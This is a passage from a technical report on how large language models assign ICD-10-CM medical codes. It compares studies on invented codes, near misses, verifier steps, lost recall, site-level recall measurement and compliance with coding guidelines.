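Giving the model a list of real codes to choose from almost eliminates invented ones. When Born and colleagues had a program search SNOMED CT and offer five candidates for each phrase, GPT-5.2 invented no codes and the two Claude models invented one each. Retired codes fell below 1%.

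De Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models as medical code selectors*, found the same in a test of 33 models. They used 437 short phrases in Brazilian Portuguese that people had typed into a search engine for ICPC-2, a primary care classification with about 1,300 categories. For each phrase, the models received the search results and had to choose one code or none. Most models invented almost no codes. The researchers suspect that this was because of the search results, but did not test it. The task was also much easier than coding a note, because someone had already extracted the phrase and the classification is small.

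Tree search also returns only billable codes, but Boyle and colleagues report a precision of just 0.087 for it with GPT-4 in *Automated clinical coding using off-the-shelf large language models*. In one case it returned both B27.80 and B27.89, the codes for the same type of mononucleosis without and with complications.

Choosing from a list can hide errors. In the ICPC-2 test, the models rarely used the option to return no code, and at least one chose a code for an unintelligible phrase. In 49% of the wrong choices, a right code was on the list. In the other 51%, the list held no right code, either because the phrase was too vague or because the search had missed it. A model working from memory might have invented a code in some of these cases, and a lookup would have caught it. A wrong code chosen from a list is still a real code, so the lookup accepts it.

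### Why a valid code can still be wrong

A validity check doesn't use the clinical note, so a given code gets the same result for every patient. M10.9 (gout) passes whether or not the patient has gout, and a system that assigned I10 (hypertension) to every encounter would produce no invalid codes.

Yock and colleagues tested this separation directly. Their software rejected any code that the model had not found earlier in the official lists, and the model could read the full tabular entry for each candidate. Even so, only 36% to 56% of the models' submitted codes matched the MIMIC-IV reference codes. Of those that did not match, 74% to 95% were codes that the model had looked up and decided to submit. Some of these may be defensible, since the reference codes are themselves unreliable, but the lookup could not have distinguished them from the errors.

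In Born and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 0.61 when it found the phrases and wrote the codes from memory, but 0.23 when it had to choose codes from search results. The search step removed the invented codes but lowered the F1, probably because the five candidates per phrase often did not include the right one.

Vendors may use "hallucination" to mean either a code that does not exist or a real code for a condition the patient does not have. *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025), whose full title includes "zero-hallucination", defines both types but guarantees only that its codes exist. A buyer offered "zero-hallucination" coding should also ask for its precision.

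### Training can replace invented codes with near misses

In *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o mini and three small Llama models on all 74,260 pairs of codes and descriptions in the code set. On the same pairs, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 3% to 97%, and the Llama models reached 99%. The models had memorised the list, but the Llama models still got almost nothing right on real discharge summaries.

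The researchers sorted the errors into four types:

- codes that do not exist
- codes at the wrong level of detail
- the wrong number of codes
- mistyped characters, such as two digits in the wrong order

Most types of error became rarer after training, but errors in the level of detail increased in some models. Hou and colleagues attribute this to the models assigning more specific codes where they had previously used broad categories. This is a mixed result for hospitals, because a lookup catches a broad category, which is not billable, but accepts a specific code with the wrong detail.

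After a second round of training, which included 10,000 real discharge summaries, the smallest Llama model gave the right first code for 69.2% of 2,211 test summaries and the right three-character category for 87.2%, so 58% of the wrong first codes were in the right category. All the test patients had mainly circulatory diseases, so the result may not hold for other specialties.

Hou and colleagues also examined 535 wrong codes from real notes. Checking against a code list cannot detect any of the four types of error they found. In 42% of cases, nothing in the documentation supported the code, as when the model coded tobacco dependence for a patient whose note never mentioned smoking. Training on MIMIC-IV may encourage such guesses. In another 38%, the note lacked the details needed for the diagnosis. The rest came from breaking coding rules (12%) or misreading context (8%), such as coding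 a past cervical cancer as current.

Other studies find that accuracy falls as codes become more specific. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026), a fine-tuned Llama 3 70B had an F1 of 0.86 on categories and 0.70 on exact codes, using synthetic notes. The drop was larger in *Evaluating Hierarchical Clinical Document Classification Using Reasoning-Based LLMs* by Mustafa, Naseem and Rahimi Azghadi (2025), where DeepSeek Chat's F1 on I21, acute myocardial infarction, was 0.41 at category level and zero on anything more specific. Their method may have contributed, because they reduced each discharge summary to a list of medical terms before giving it to the model, which can remove the context needed to choose a code's final characters.

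### Generate, expand and verify

Yuan and colleagues designed a method specifically for near misses. In their tests, most near misses went wrong in the last one or two levels of the code tree, for example in the side of the body or in whether the patient had a complication. A typical error was I11.0, hypertensive heart disease with heart failure, in place of I11.9, the same disease without it. The method has three steps:

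1. A model reads the note and proposes codes.
2. A program expands each proposed code into a list of related ones. It adds the code's siblings and cousins in the tabular list, and the codes that the alphabetical index links to it directly or through one other code.
3. A second model, the verifier, reads the note and picks the candidate that fits best.

The second step needs no language model, because the program takes the relations from the official lists. This step usually adds tens of candidates and never more than about 0.5% of the code set.

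For one note about a patient with pain in the left knee, the model wrote the correct description but attached M25.561, the code for the right knee. M25.562, for the left knee, is a sibling of M25.561, so the program added it to the list and the verifier chose it. Some corrections are only partial. In another case, the model proposed R78.71, an abnormal lead level in the blood, where the reference code was R79.9, an unspecified abnormal finding of blood chemistry. The verifier changed it to R78.9, which is closer in meaning but still wrong.

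Yuan and colleagues tested the verifier, Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2, separately on lists that always contained the right code. When the list held sibling codes, it chose correctly 88.3% of the time from the descriptions alone and 82.1% of the time when it also saw the codes. When the list held all the related codes, it was right 82.2% of the time from the descriptions alone and 77.3% with the codes added. A developer should therefore show the verifier only the descriptions and let a program convert its choice back into a code.

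The whole method's results on the 120 outpatient test notes are less impressive. The last column gives the F1 for an ideal verifier that picks the right code whenever it is on the list.

| Source of the first codes | F1 before | F1 after verification | F1 with an ideal verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 0.416 | 0.472 | 0.541 |
| Claude Haiku 3, fine-tuned | 0.569 | 0.576 | 0.673 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v1 | 0.556 | 0.555 | 0.664 |
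| PLM-ICD | 0.248 | 0.294 | 0.319 |

Verification helped the two weakest sources and made almost no difference to the other two. Sonnet 3.5 v2 was the verifier in every row, so Haiku 3's gain may reflect a stronger model reviewing a weaker one. Yuan and colleagues write that the method improves all the models, by up to 16 points of F1 for Haiku 3. Fine-tuning on 67 notes accounts for 15.3 of those points and verification for 0.7.

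The ideal verifier's scores are far below 1 because the list depends on the model's first guess. If the model overlooks a condition, there is no code to expand, and if it picks the wrong part of the tree, the right code may not be on the list. In the outpatient example from the first section, a system that proposes I10 needs to reach I12.9. The two codes are neither siblings nor cousins, so only a link in the index could add I12.9 to the list.

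The related codes also leave out a code's own children, so expanding M62.83 does not necessarily add M62.830, the billable code for a muscle spasm of the back. The verifier picks the best candidate from each list, so if the model wrongly proposes a gout code, the verifier will probably choose another gout code instead of deleting it.

Longer lists of related codes are not clearly better. With siblings alone, F1 after verification was 0.480 for Haiku 3 and 0.565 for Sonnet 3.5 v1, slightly higher than with all the related codes. These differences are small for a sample of 120 notes, but checking only siblings is also the cheapest option, so it is a sensible place to start.

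### The order of checks

The cheap checks should come first, so that the model or a person has to compare fewer codes with the note.

1. **Clean up the text.** Remove any comments the model added, and write the code in the same format as the list. MIMIC, for example, leaves out the decimal point.
2. **Look up the code** in the list of billable codes for the date of service or discharge.
3. **Find out why a code failed.** If it is still in the tabular list for that date, it is not billable. If it is only in an earlier edition, it is retired. If it is in no edition, the model invented it. A code that appears only in a later edition is too new for the encounter.
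4. **Compare the official title with the model's description.** This requires a prompt that asks for a description with every code.
5. **Compare the title with the note.** The note has to support the condition and every detail in the title, such as the side or stage.
6. **Compare the code with its siblings.** This finds codes that are less specific than the note allows. N18.30, stage 3 unspecified, passes the fifth check for a patient with stage 3b disease, but its sibling N18.32 fits better.

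The fourth check is easy to overlook because it needs only the code list and the model's output. It would have caught the knee error. GPT-4 made a similar mistake when it described C63.2, the code for cancer of the scrotum, as cancer of the left testis. In *Foundation Agents Meet Agentic Deep Research* (2026), GPT-5 described O34.13, which covers benign tumours of the uterus in late pregnancy, as a code for a uterine scar.

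Software should not repair an invalid code by switching to the nearest valid one. Changing N18.3 to N18.30 would pass the lookup but lose any 3a or 3b stage the clinician recorded. It is safer to offer the billable codes under N18.3 as candidates and compare them with the note. Testers should also count invalid codes before any repair, since a filter can hide how often the model generates them.

Suppose a system returns these six codes for the outpatient note in the first section:

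| Code | Model's description | Failed check | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| I12.9 | Hypertensive chronic kidney disease | None | Correct |
| Z88.00 | Penicillin allergy | Lookup | Never existed; the right code is Z88.0 |
| N18.3 | Chronic kidney disease, stage 3b | Lookup | Not billable; the note supports N18.32 |
| M17.11 | Primary osteoarthritis of the left knee | Title against description | M17.11 is the right knee |
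| M10.9 | Gout | Title against note | The note mentions only possible gout |
| E11.9 | Type 2 diabetes without complications | None | Wrong; the right code is E11.22 |

E11.9 passes because none of these checks applies the rule that presumes a link between diabetes and kidney disease.

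## Finding the codes a system missed

Suppose a system returns I12.9, N18.32, E11.22 and M17.12 for the outpatient note in the first section. All four codes are right, and each passes every check in the previous section. But the list lacks Z88.0 for the penicillin allergy, and a reviewer who only checks those four codes against the note will find nothing wrong. To find the missing code, the reviewer has to read the whole note and look for conditions the system did not code.

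A missed code is harder to notice than a wrong one, because a wrong code appears on the screen for someone to question. Some misses do leave a trace. If a system returns M17.11 instead of M17.12, the reviewer can see that the code is for the wrong knee and correct it. Probably only a minority of misses are like this. On MDACE, KREL missed 255 of the 541 reference codes, and Chen and colleagues report that 22.7% of its 304 wrong codes, or about 69, were siblings of a reference code. At most about a quarter of the missed codes therefore had a sibling in KREL's output.

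### Where recall is lost

KREL searches the code tree for candidates, keeps the highest-ranked ones and passes them to a verifier. Chen and colleagues report precision and recall after each step. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Step | Codes per note | Precision | Recall | Reference codes still on the list | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 467 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 397 | 144 |
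| Reranking | 49 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 335 | 62 |
| Verifier | 10 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 286 | 49 |

More than half of the missed codes never became candidates. The later steps cannot recover them, except for a few combination codes that the verifier may add when the list contains their component codes.

The search can miss a code because the model extracted no phrase for the condition, or because the phrase did not match the code's description. Extraction seems to matter more. When Chen and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's extraction with medSpaCy, a standard medical term finder, final recall fell from 0.53 to 0.19. They also compared four ways of searching the code list, and recall after the search stayed between 0.71 and 0.73. But all four methods rely on the same similarity scores, so a weakness in those scores would affect them all.

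Motzfeldt and colleagues measured the loss from extraction by searching the alphabetical index twice, once with the phrases their model extracted and once with the passages MDACE's human coders had highlighted. The table shows recall for different numbers of index terms per phrase.

| Index terms per phrase | Model's phrases | Human coders' passages |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 25 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
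| 100 | 0.68 | 0.88 |

Retrieving five candidate terms for each passage a human selected found more codes than retrieving a hundred for each phrase the model extracted. Longer candidate lists therefore do not make up for poor extraction.

In the full Code Like Humans workflow, recall was 0.62 after the first step, 0.53 after the second, 0.47 after the third and 0.46 at the end. The prompts probably contribute to the later losses. The third step's prompt limits the model to at most one code in each group, even if two are right. The last step's prompt includes an instruction to prioritise precision over recall. A buyer should ask a vendor whether its prompts contain instructions like these.

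RAG-Coding's recall barely changes after its first step. Gan and colleagues tested it with GPT-4.1 and measured a recall of 0.54 for the model's first list of codes, 0.53 after the check against the tabular list and 0.54 at the end.

### Which codes go missing

Gan and colleagues examined RAG-Coding's output for 20 test samples. The largest groups of codes missing from its first list were Z codes (14), which mostly record a patient's status and history, and circulatory codes (11). Together they made up only about a quarter of the misses, since the model missed roughly 100 of about 160 reference codes. Both groups are also among the largest in MDACE's test notes, so an evaluator needs the recall for each group to tell whether a system is worse at finding Z codes than other codes.

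Motzfeldt and colleagues compared recall by chapter, again using both the model's phrases and the human coders' passages. The comparison separates two kinds of blind spot:

| Chapters | Model's phrases | Human coders' passages | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory, genitourinary | High recall | High recall | None |
| Mental disorders, eye, Z codes | Low | Higher | The model overlooks the evidence |
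| Neoplasms, injuries, external causes | Low | Low | The search does not link the evidence to the right index term |

They then looked at the evidence for the mental health codes and Z codes that the model missed. The first column below gives examples of the wording they found, and the second gives the code each would usually need under current rules.

| In the note | Usual code |
|---|---|
| "Hx of CVA" (history of stroke) | Z86.73, if the stroke left no lasting effects |
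| "quit smoking" | Z87.891, personal history of nicotine dependence |
| "DNR" (do not resuscitate) | Z66 |
| "warfarin" | Z79.01, long-term use of anticoagulants |
| "depression" | F32.A, if the note gives no further detail |

Most of these phrases do not name a current disease, so a model extracting diagnoses can easily miss them. The extraction prompt specified the "most relevant" terms, which may have led the model to leave out minor ones, although the prompt also specified an exhaustive search.

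**Injuries.** An injury often needs several codes, including one for its cause and one for the place where it happened. Yock and colleagues found that, among the codes their tool-using models missed, 66% of injury codes, 86% of cause codes and 83% of place codes had never appeared in a search result. They point out that coders report the place because the guidelines call for it, and the note may contain nothing that prompts a model to look for it. Access to the official lists, including the index of external causes, helped somewhat. Claude Opus 4.6's recall on the most common codes in this group was 0.03 from memory and 0.24 with the lists.

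**Rare codes.** When Claude Opus 4.6 could use the official lists, its recall was 0.40 on rare codes and 0.51 on common ones. Its searches found 59% of the rare codes, but it left out about a third of those, and finding more candidates would not fix those omissions.

Le, Haddadan and Thieu (2025) found in *ACE-ICD* that 22% of the passages highlighted in MDACE contain an abbreviation. They had Llama 3.1 70B write out the abbreviations in a classifier's training notes, then trained the classifier to give the same answer for the original and expanded notes. Micro F1 on the 50 most common codes in MIMIC-III rose from 0.735 to 0.750. F1 for a history of tobacco use rose from 0.13 to 0.33, though the study does not show how much of that gain came from the abbreviations.

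Automatic expansion also introduces errors. Llama 3.1 70B expanded only 61% of abbreviations exactly right, and it expanded "opa" (oropharyngeal airway) as "office of personnel administration". A much smaller version got 19% right, and the classifier did worse with that version's expansions than with none. A site that expands abbreviations should therefore also give the system the original text.

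Ordinary wording also causes systems to miss codes. In their paper on the CoLa-ICD classifier, Cheng and colleagues describe a patient's note that recorded "actual drinking of bleach". A rival classifier failed to return the code for the toxic effect of a caustic substance.

**Long notes.** Cheng and colleagues put the typical discharge summary at 1,500 to 2,000 words, with only a few short passages supporting each code. A model could plausibly overlook more of these passages as notes get longer, but the evidence for this is indirect, and a site would have to check by comparing recall on its shorter and longer records.

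A system can miss a code because the note does not support it. *LearnActCoder* used a model to sort the 551 codes that its system missed on 25 MIMIC-III notes. The model classed 243 of them (44%) as codes that the discharge summary did not seem to support, 211 as documented conditions that the system had overlooked, and 67 as errors in the level of detail. No professional coder checked these labels, and the model may have attributed too many misses to the documentation.

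### Comorbidities that a verifier deletes

A verifier can also delete a right code. In the 20 samples that Gan and colleagues examined, RAG-Coding's check against the tabular list removed 43 codes, 39 of them correctly. The four mistakes were all comorbidities, meaning other conditions that the patient had alongside the main one:

- F17.200, nicotine dependence
- E11.9, type 2 diabetes without complications
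- F32.A, depression
- M19.90, osteoarthritis

Each missed condition appeared only once or twice in the note, usually in the past medical history. Nothing in the tabular list conflicted with these codes. Gan and colleagues suspect that the model loses track of brief mentions in a long note, but they did not test this.

The deletions were 91% accurate, but the mistakes are hard to catch because deleted codes do not appear in the final list, so the system should keep a record of every deletion. All 39 correct deletions had one of four reasons: another diagnosis already covered the symptom, the code had the wrong side or subtype, its description contradicted the note, or the provider had not documented the diagnosis. To limit mistakes, a developer could require the verifier to give one of these reasons with a quotation from the note, and send the code to a person if it cannot. However, the researchers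 assigned the reasons afterwards, and a model might make one up.

Verifiers are much worse at adding codes. The check against the tabular list added none in the 20 samples, although Gan and colleagues designed it to supply missing companion codes. The later check against the guidelines added ten codes, only two of them correct. Six of the eight wrong additions were more specific than the note supported.

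### Measuring misses at a site

Checking the codes a system returns gives its precision, but measuring its recall requires a full answer key, such as the one for the local test set described earlier.

Suppose a hospital draws 60 inpatient stays at random. The two independent coders assign 540 and 525 of the required codes, with 480 in common, so together they find 585. The senior coder finds another 15, so the final key has 600 codes. The coders' recall is 0.90 and 0.88. The system returns 700 codes, and 420 of them are in the key, so its recall is 0.70 and its precision is 0.60.

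A hospital that cannot afford the senior coder's search can estimate how many codes both coders missed. If the coders overlook codes independently of each other, the total is about 540 × 525 / 480 = 591, or 6 more than they found. This estimate is usually too low, because codes that one coder overlooks tend to be hard for the other too. In this example, both coders missed 15 codes.

The evaluator then calculates recall for each group of codes:

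| Group | Required codes | Found | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z codes | 90 | 45 | 0.50 | 0.40–0.60 |
| Circulatory | 120 | 90 | 0.75 | 0.67–0.82 |
| Mental disorders | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.33–0.67 |
| Injuries and external causes | 20 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.15–0.52 |
| All others | 340 | 264 | 0.78 | 0.73–0.82 |
| All codes | 600 | 420 | 0.70 | 0.66–0.74 |

The sample is large enough to show that the system is worse at Z codes than at circulatory codes, but too small to estimate recall for injury codes precisely. The true value could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.52. Narrowing that interval to about 0.10 on either side would take about 80 injury codes. At the rate in this sample, the hospital would need 240 random stays to find that many, so it would be less work to draw extra injury cases and report them separately.

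These intervals are too narrow because errors cluster within records. A hospital can allow for this with a bootstrap, as Yock and colleagues do. A program draws 60 stays at random with replacement from the 60 in the sample, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates recall. It repeats this 10,000 times and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. Yock and colleagues' interval for recall on common codes is about a third wider than the simple formula gives. A similar widening here would make the interval for all codes about 0.65 to 0.75.

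Next, the evaluator finds out where the system lost each of the 180 missed codes. This requires a log of the extracted phrases, the candidates, the shortlist and the verifier's decisions, so the hospital should ask for one before it signs a contract. For each missed code, the evaluator works through the rows below in order and stops at the first one that applies. The last column gives the recall the system would have if it lost no codes at that point.

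| Where the system lost the code | Missed codes | Highest possible recall after a fix |
|---|---|---|
| It never received the document with the evidence | 30 | 0.75 |
| It extracted no phrase for the condition | 72 | 0.82 |
| The search did not return the code | 36 | 0.76 |
| The code did not make the shortlist | 18 | 0.73 |
| The verifier rejected the code | 24 | 0.74 |

Better extraction would raise recall the most, but to about 0.80 rather than 0.82, because the recovered codes still have to pass the later steps. The system returned 420 (84%) of the 498 codes for which it had extracted a phrase, and the 0.80 estimate assumes that it would return the same share of the 72 codes lost at extraction. The losses in the first row come from a fault in how the hospital connected the system to its records, which a better model would not fix.

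The evaluator should also mark which of the 180 missed codes have a similar but incorrect code in the system's output. A reviewer has some chance of correcting these, but nothing in the output would alert them to the others.

### What raises recall and what it costs

Any method of raising recall also adds wrong codes. The share of added codes that are right is a useful measure of this trade-off. Adding a code raises F1 on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. For a system with an F1 of 0.40, additions raise F1 if more than 20% of them are right.

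Without its verifier, KREL would return about 49 codes per note instead of 10. Over the 61 test notes, this would add about 2,400 codes, of which about 49 (2%) would be correct. Passing more candidates to the verifier makes more sense than removing it, but Motzfeldt and colleagues found that the checking steps in their system became less accurate as the number of wrong candidates grew. Gan and colleagues considered adding codes from a search to those the model proposed from memory, but decided against it because the two lists overlapped heavily and the extra codes were mostly irrelevant.

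Yock and colleagues gave their models access to predictions from PLM-ICD, a classifier, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 did better on rare codes. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse because it focused on checking the suggestions and made 31% fewer searches of its own.

**Repeated runs.** Chen and colleagues compared a single reasoned answer with a vote over several answers. When the model could return any ICD-10-CM code, voting left recall at 0.26 on MDACE and raised it from 0.23 to 0.25 on MIMIC-IV. When the model could choose only from the benchmark's own codes, voting raised recall on MDACE from 0.31 to 0.43, but Chen and colleagues took those scores from an earlier paper. Voting tends to discard codes that only one run found. Pooling the codes from all runs and sending them to a verifier should find more correct codes, but it would also give the verifier more wrong codes to reject.

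In LearnActCoder, one agent proposes codes, a second agent criticises them, and the first revises its list. On 250 MIMIC-IV notes, this raised recall from 0.41 to 0.48 and lowered precision from 0.45 to 0.36. About one in six of the added codes was right, slightly too few to raise F1, which fell from 0.41 to 0.40. The developers then gave both agents lessons from past errors, including missed codes. Recall fell to 0.45 and precision rose to 0.40, so reminding a model of missed codes does not necessarily help it find more.

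*A data and knowledge cross-level fusion-driven learning framework for detecting missing diagnosis* describes a model that searches records only for diagnoses missing from the discharge list. The model flagged 37.8% of records from six Chinese hospitals, a figure that includes any false alarms. Combining the model with a rule-based system raised precision by 6.7% to 13.4%, which matters because staff stop paying attention to alerts that are often wrong.

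A separate pass over the patient's past history targets the codes that systems often overlook. The model, or a second model, reads only the past history, social history and medication list, and proposes a code for each item. Yock and colleagues' prompt includes a similar instruction to reread the note section by section, and LearnActCoder's prompt asks the model what it missed in each category. Neither study tested its instruction separately. The pass should include only past conditions that affect the current stay, because inpatient coders don't report the others. Otherwise, it would add a code for every old illness in the record.

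In the worked example, suppose such a pass adds 90 codes, and 30 of them are among the 45 missing Z codes. Recall rises from 0.70 to 0.75, precision falls from 0.60 to 0.57, and F1 stays at 0.65. A reviewer would have to check three extra codes for every two stays, and one in three would be right. The hospital can time its coders on a few dozen stays to see whether checking these codes is faster than searching the history themselves.

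## Testing compliance with the coding guidelines

A code can pass every check described so far and still break a coding rule, as E11.9 did for the patient with diabetes and chronic kidney disease. Catching such errors requires testing whether a set of codes follows the coding guidelines and the notes in the tabular list.

### Seven rules that models break

The table shows one breach of each rule, with the relevant section of the guidelines in force since 1 October 2026. The first example comes from Yuan and colleagues, and the others are invented. Each row lists only the codes that the rule affects.

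| Rule | In the record | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms of a diagnosed disease (I.B.5) | Clinic visit: difficulty walking because of a displaced disc in the lower back | M51.27, R26.2 | M51.27 |
| Uncertain diagnoses (IV.H) | Clinic visit: pain in the right lower abdomen, suspected appendicitis | K37 | R10.31 |
| Combination codes (I.C.9.a.3) | Hypertension, chronic systolic heart failure, chronic kidney disease stage 4 | I11.0, I12.9, I50.22, N18.4 | I13.0, I50.22, N18.4 |
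| Mutually exclusive codes (I.A.12.a) | Type 1 diabetes in one note, type 2 in another | E10.9, E11.9 | One of the two, after a query to the provider |
| Companion codes (I.B.7) | Urinary tract infection caused by *E. coli* | N39.0 | N39.0, B96.20 |
| Diagnoses inferred from test results (III.B) | Hospital stay: haemoglobin 9.8, no mention of anaemia | D64.9 | No code |
| Order (I.C.9.b) | Admission for a heart attack (NSTEMI) in a patient with coronary artery disease | I25.10, I21.4 | I21.4, I25.10 |

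Under section I.B.5, codes for symptoms that routinely accompany a disease "should not be assigned as additional codes, unless otherwise instructed by the classification". The displaced disc (M51.27) explains the difficulty walking (R26.2), so the coder reports only the disc. Yuan and colleagues found that models frequently add the symptom anyway. Deleting every symptom code would also be wrong, because section I.B.6 requires codes for symptoms that do not routinely accompany the disease. For example, under section I.C.10.e, the coder leaves out a cough for a patient with a vaping-related disorder (U07.0) but can report diarrhoea.

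Another common error in coding outpatient notes, according to Yuan and colleagues, is coding suspected conditions as if they were confirmed. Section IV.H instructs outpatient coders to code "to the highest degree of certainty", so for a patient with pain and suspected appendicitis, they should code the pain. If a hospital discharged the same patient with "suspected appendicitis", K37 (appendicitis) would be correct under the inpatient rule, section II.H. That rule covers only diagnoses that are still uncertain at discharge. A system that reads each note separately and pools the codes can easily break it, for example by coding a "possible pulmonary embolism" from an admission note when the doctors later ruled it out.

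A filter for words like "suspected" would not be enough. Under section I.C.10.c, an inpatient with suspected avian influenza gets a code from J11, for influenza from an unidentified virus, rather than from J09, which includes avian influenza. A "borderline" diagnosis does not count as uncertain. Under section I.B.17, inpatient and outpatient coders report it as confirmed unless the classification has a specific entry for it, as it does for borderline diabetes.

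The wrong set in the third row comes from applying the rules for heart disease and kidney disease separately. When a patient has hypertension, heart disease and kidney disease, CMS and NCHS write that "a code from I13 should be used, not codes from I11 or I12". I13.0 still needs I50.22 for the type of heart failure and N18.4 for the stage of kidney disease. If the provider had documented that the kidney disease was unrelated to the hypertension, the right set would be I11.0, I50.22 and N18.4.

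E10, the category for type 1 diabetes, has an excludes1 note for type 2 diabetes. In the example, the record contradicts itself, and section I.A.19 requires the coder to query the provider, so a system that can return only codes cannot give the right answer.

N39.0 has a "use additional code" note for the organism that caused the infection, but under section I.B.7, N39.0 alone would be correct for a patient whose record does not name the organism.

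Under section III.B, inpatient coders do not report abnormal findings "unless the provider indicates their clinical significance". If the provider ordered more tests or prescribed treatment because of the result, the coder may ask them whether to add a diagnosis. In one of Yuan and colleagues' cases, a model misread a haemoglobin result as haemoglobin A1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and assigned a diabetes code. Overruling a provider is also an error, because section I.A.19 states that "the provider's statement that the patient has a particular condition is sufficient". A system should therefore keep the code for a documented anaemia even if the haemoglobin looks normal.

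Scans need separate treatment because the rules differ for outpatients and inpatients. Section IV.K allows an outpatient coder to report a diagnosis that a physician confirmed when interpreting a test. Pneumonia in a radiologist's final report can therefore justify J18.9 for an outpatient, but an inpatient coder needs the patient's provider to document it. Similarly, under Section I.B.14 the coder may take the body mass index (BMI) from a dietitian's note, but the provider has to document the obesity.

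The principal diagnosis of a hospital stay is the condition "established after study to be chiefly responsible" for the admission. "After study" means that the coder uses what the doctors eventually found, not the complaint on arrival. Section II.C of the guidelines allows any of several diagnoses to come first if they meet the definition equally, so a test of code order has to accept any of them as the first code.

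Inpatient claims from general acute care hospitals also need an indicator for most diagnoses showing whether the condition was present on admission. For example, pneumonia that begins on the fourth day of the stay is marked N. KREL and RAG-Coding do not return this indicator, so a person or another program would have to add it.

### Why F1 barely changes

Suppose the correct list for a hospital stay has 15 codes, about the average in MDACE-2025, and a system's only mistake is one of the errors in the table.

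| Error | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a symptom code that the rules forbid | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Returns I11.0 and I12.9 instead of I13.0 | 14 | 2 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Leaves out the code for the organism | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Lists coronary artery disease before the heart attack | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

These are the effects on a single stay. The average over a test set changes much less, because most codes do not depend on rules about other codes.

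Chen and colleagues counted 30 rule-dependent codes among the 541 reference codes, which is why removing the rules from KREL lowered its F1 on MDACE only from 0.51 to 0.49. Seventeen of the 30 involved a link between two codes, such as "code first", and the other 13 were combination codes. KREL passes the rules to its verifier as hints. For example, if D63.1 (anaemia in chronic kidney disease) and N18.32 are both candidates, the prompt includes a hint that the kidney disease comes first.

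The differences between systems are much larger on the 30 codes themselves. The table compares KREL with Code Like Humans and GPT-4o using a vote over several of its answers. Some figures are calculated from the paper's error counts.

| System | Linked codes found (of 17) | Combination codes found (of 13) | All rule-dependent codes (of 30) | All other codes (of 511) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KREL | 12 | 8 | 20 (67%) | 266 (52%) |
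| GPT-4o with voting | 5 | 1 | 6 (20%) | 137 (27%) |
| Code Like Humans | 2 | 1 | 3 (10%) | 122 (24%) |

KREL finds more codes of every kind, so some of its lead is unrelated to the rules. But it did better on the rule-dependent codes than on the rest, while the other two systems did worse, which suggests that the hints help. Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the 30 codes KREL finds without the hints, which would test this directly. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for KREL's 67% runs from about 49% to 81%.

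Code Like Humans also gives its model the instructional notes, but only in the last step and only for codes already on its list. This limit and its short lists, which averaged 5 codes per note compared with KREL's 10, probably explain part of its low score.

Recall on these 30 codes cannot detect every kind of breach, because a system can find all 30 while also returning codes that the rules forbid. KREL's hints do not include excludes1 notes. Its verifier may also accept a code as "possible" if it is clinically plausible but less explicit in the note. This could admit diagnoses that no provider documented, although the prompt also calls for a quotation to support every code.

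### Checking codes against the official text

Asking a model to review its own codes does not make up for missing reference material. When Gan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 do this, its F1 on MDACE did not improve, probably because the review gave it no coding rules that it lacked when it picked the codes.

Gan and colleagues' review of 20 test samples, which turned up the deleted comorbidities described earlier, also shows how RAG-Coding handles the rules. The first step proposed 24 symptom codes, and 23 of them were wrong. The next two checks made these changes:

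| Check | Change | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular list | Removed a symptom that a diagnosis explained | 13 of 13 |
| | Removed a code with the wrong side or subtype | 13 of 13 |
| | Removed a code whose description contradicted the note | 8 of 8 |
| | Removed a diagnosis that the provider had not documented | 5 of 5 |
| | Removed a briefly mentioned comorbidity | 0 of 4 |
| Guidelines | Removed a code | 17 of 19 |
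| | Replaced a code | 2 of 2 |
| | Added a code | 2 of 10 |

The check against the tabular list worked well for two of the seven rules. It removed symptom codes such as R55 (fainting) when the patient had a diagnosis that covered them. It also removed diagnoses that the model had inferred from test results, such as anaemia from a haemoglobin value and pneumonia from a shadow on a CT scan.

The system found a summary of the relevant rules for 115 of the 128 codes that reached the guideline check and kept the other 13 by default. Most of those 13 were circulatory or respiratory codes, for which many rules apply to a whole chapter. The hypertension rules are in the circulatory chapter, so a developer should make sure the system always retrieves them.

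Both replacements were correct. One changed I10 to I12.9, as mentioned earlier, and the other changed unspecified atrial fibrillation (I48.91) to paroxysmal atrial fibrillation (I48.0). The two correct additions were the codes for sepsis (A41.9) and severe sepsis with septic shock (R65.21), which the guidelines require together.

Six of the eight wrong additions were too specific. Section I.B.2 requires coding "to the highest level of specificity documented in the medical record", but the model chose specific codes that the record didn't support. The other two were conditions the model inferred. In one, the patient had a horseshoe kidney, where the two kidneys are joined, and the model added Q60.0, the code for being born without one kidney.

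Only two of the ten additions were right, too low a proportion to raise an F1 of about 0.5. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but a cautious design would let the guideline check remove and replace codes and send its proposed additions to a person. The check could still add a code automatically when a note in the tabular list requires one and the record contains the necessary detail.

The review counted a code as right if it was among the reference codes, but a code can match the reference without quite complying with the guidelines, and the reverse. As described earlier, the MDACE instructions excluded some symptom codes that the guidelines require. Gan and colleagues do not say whether the review used the MDACE or the MDACE-2025 codes. If it used the MDACE codes, some of the 23 symptom codes it counted as wrong may have complied with the guidelines.

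### Three ways to test compliance

A hospital can run automatic checks on the code list, measure recall on the rule-dependent codes, or have an expert audit a sample. Each finds errors that the others miss.

| Test | What it needs | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rule checks | The system's codes and the official notes | Forbidden pairs, missing companion codes, some errors of order | Errors that depend on the wording of the record |
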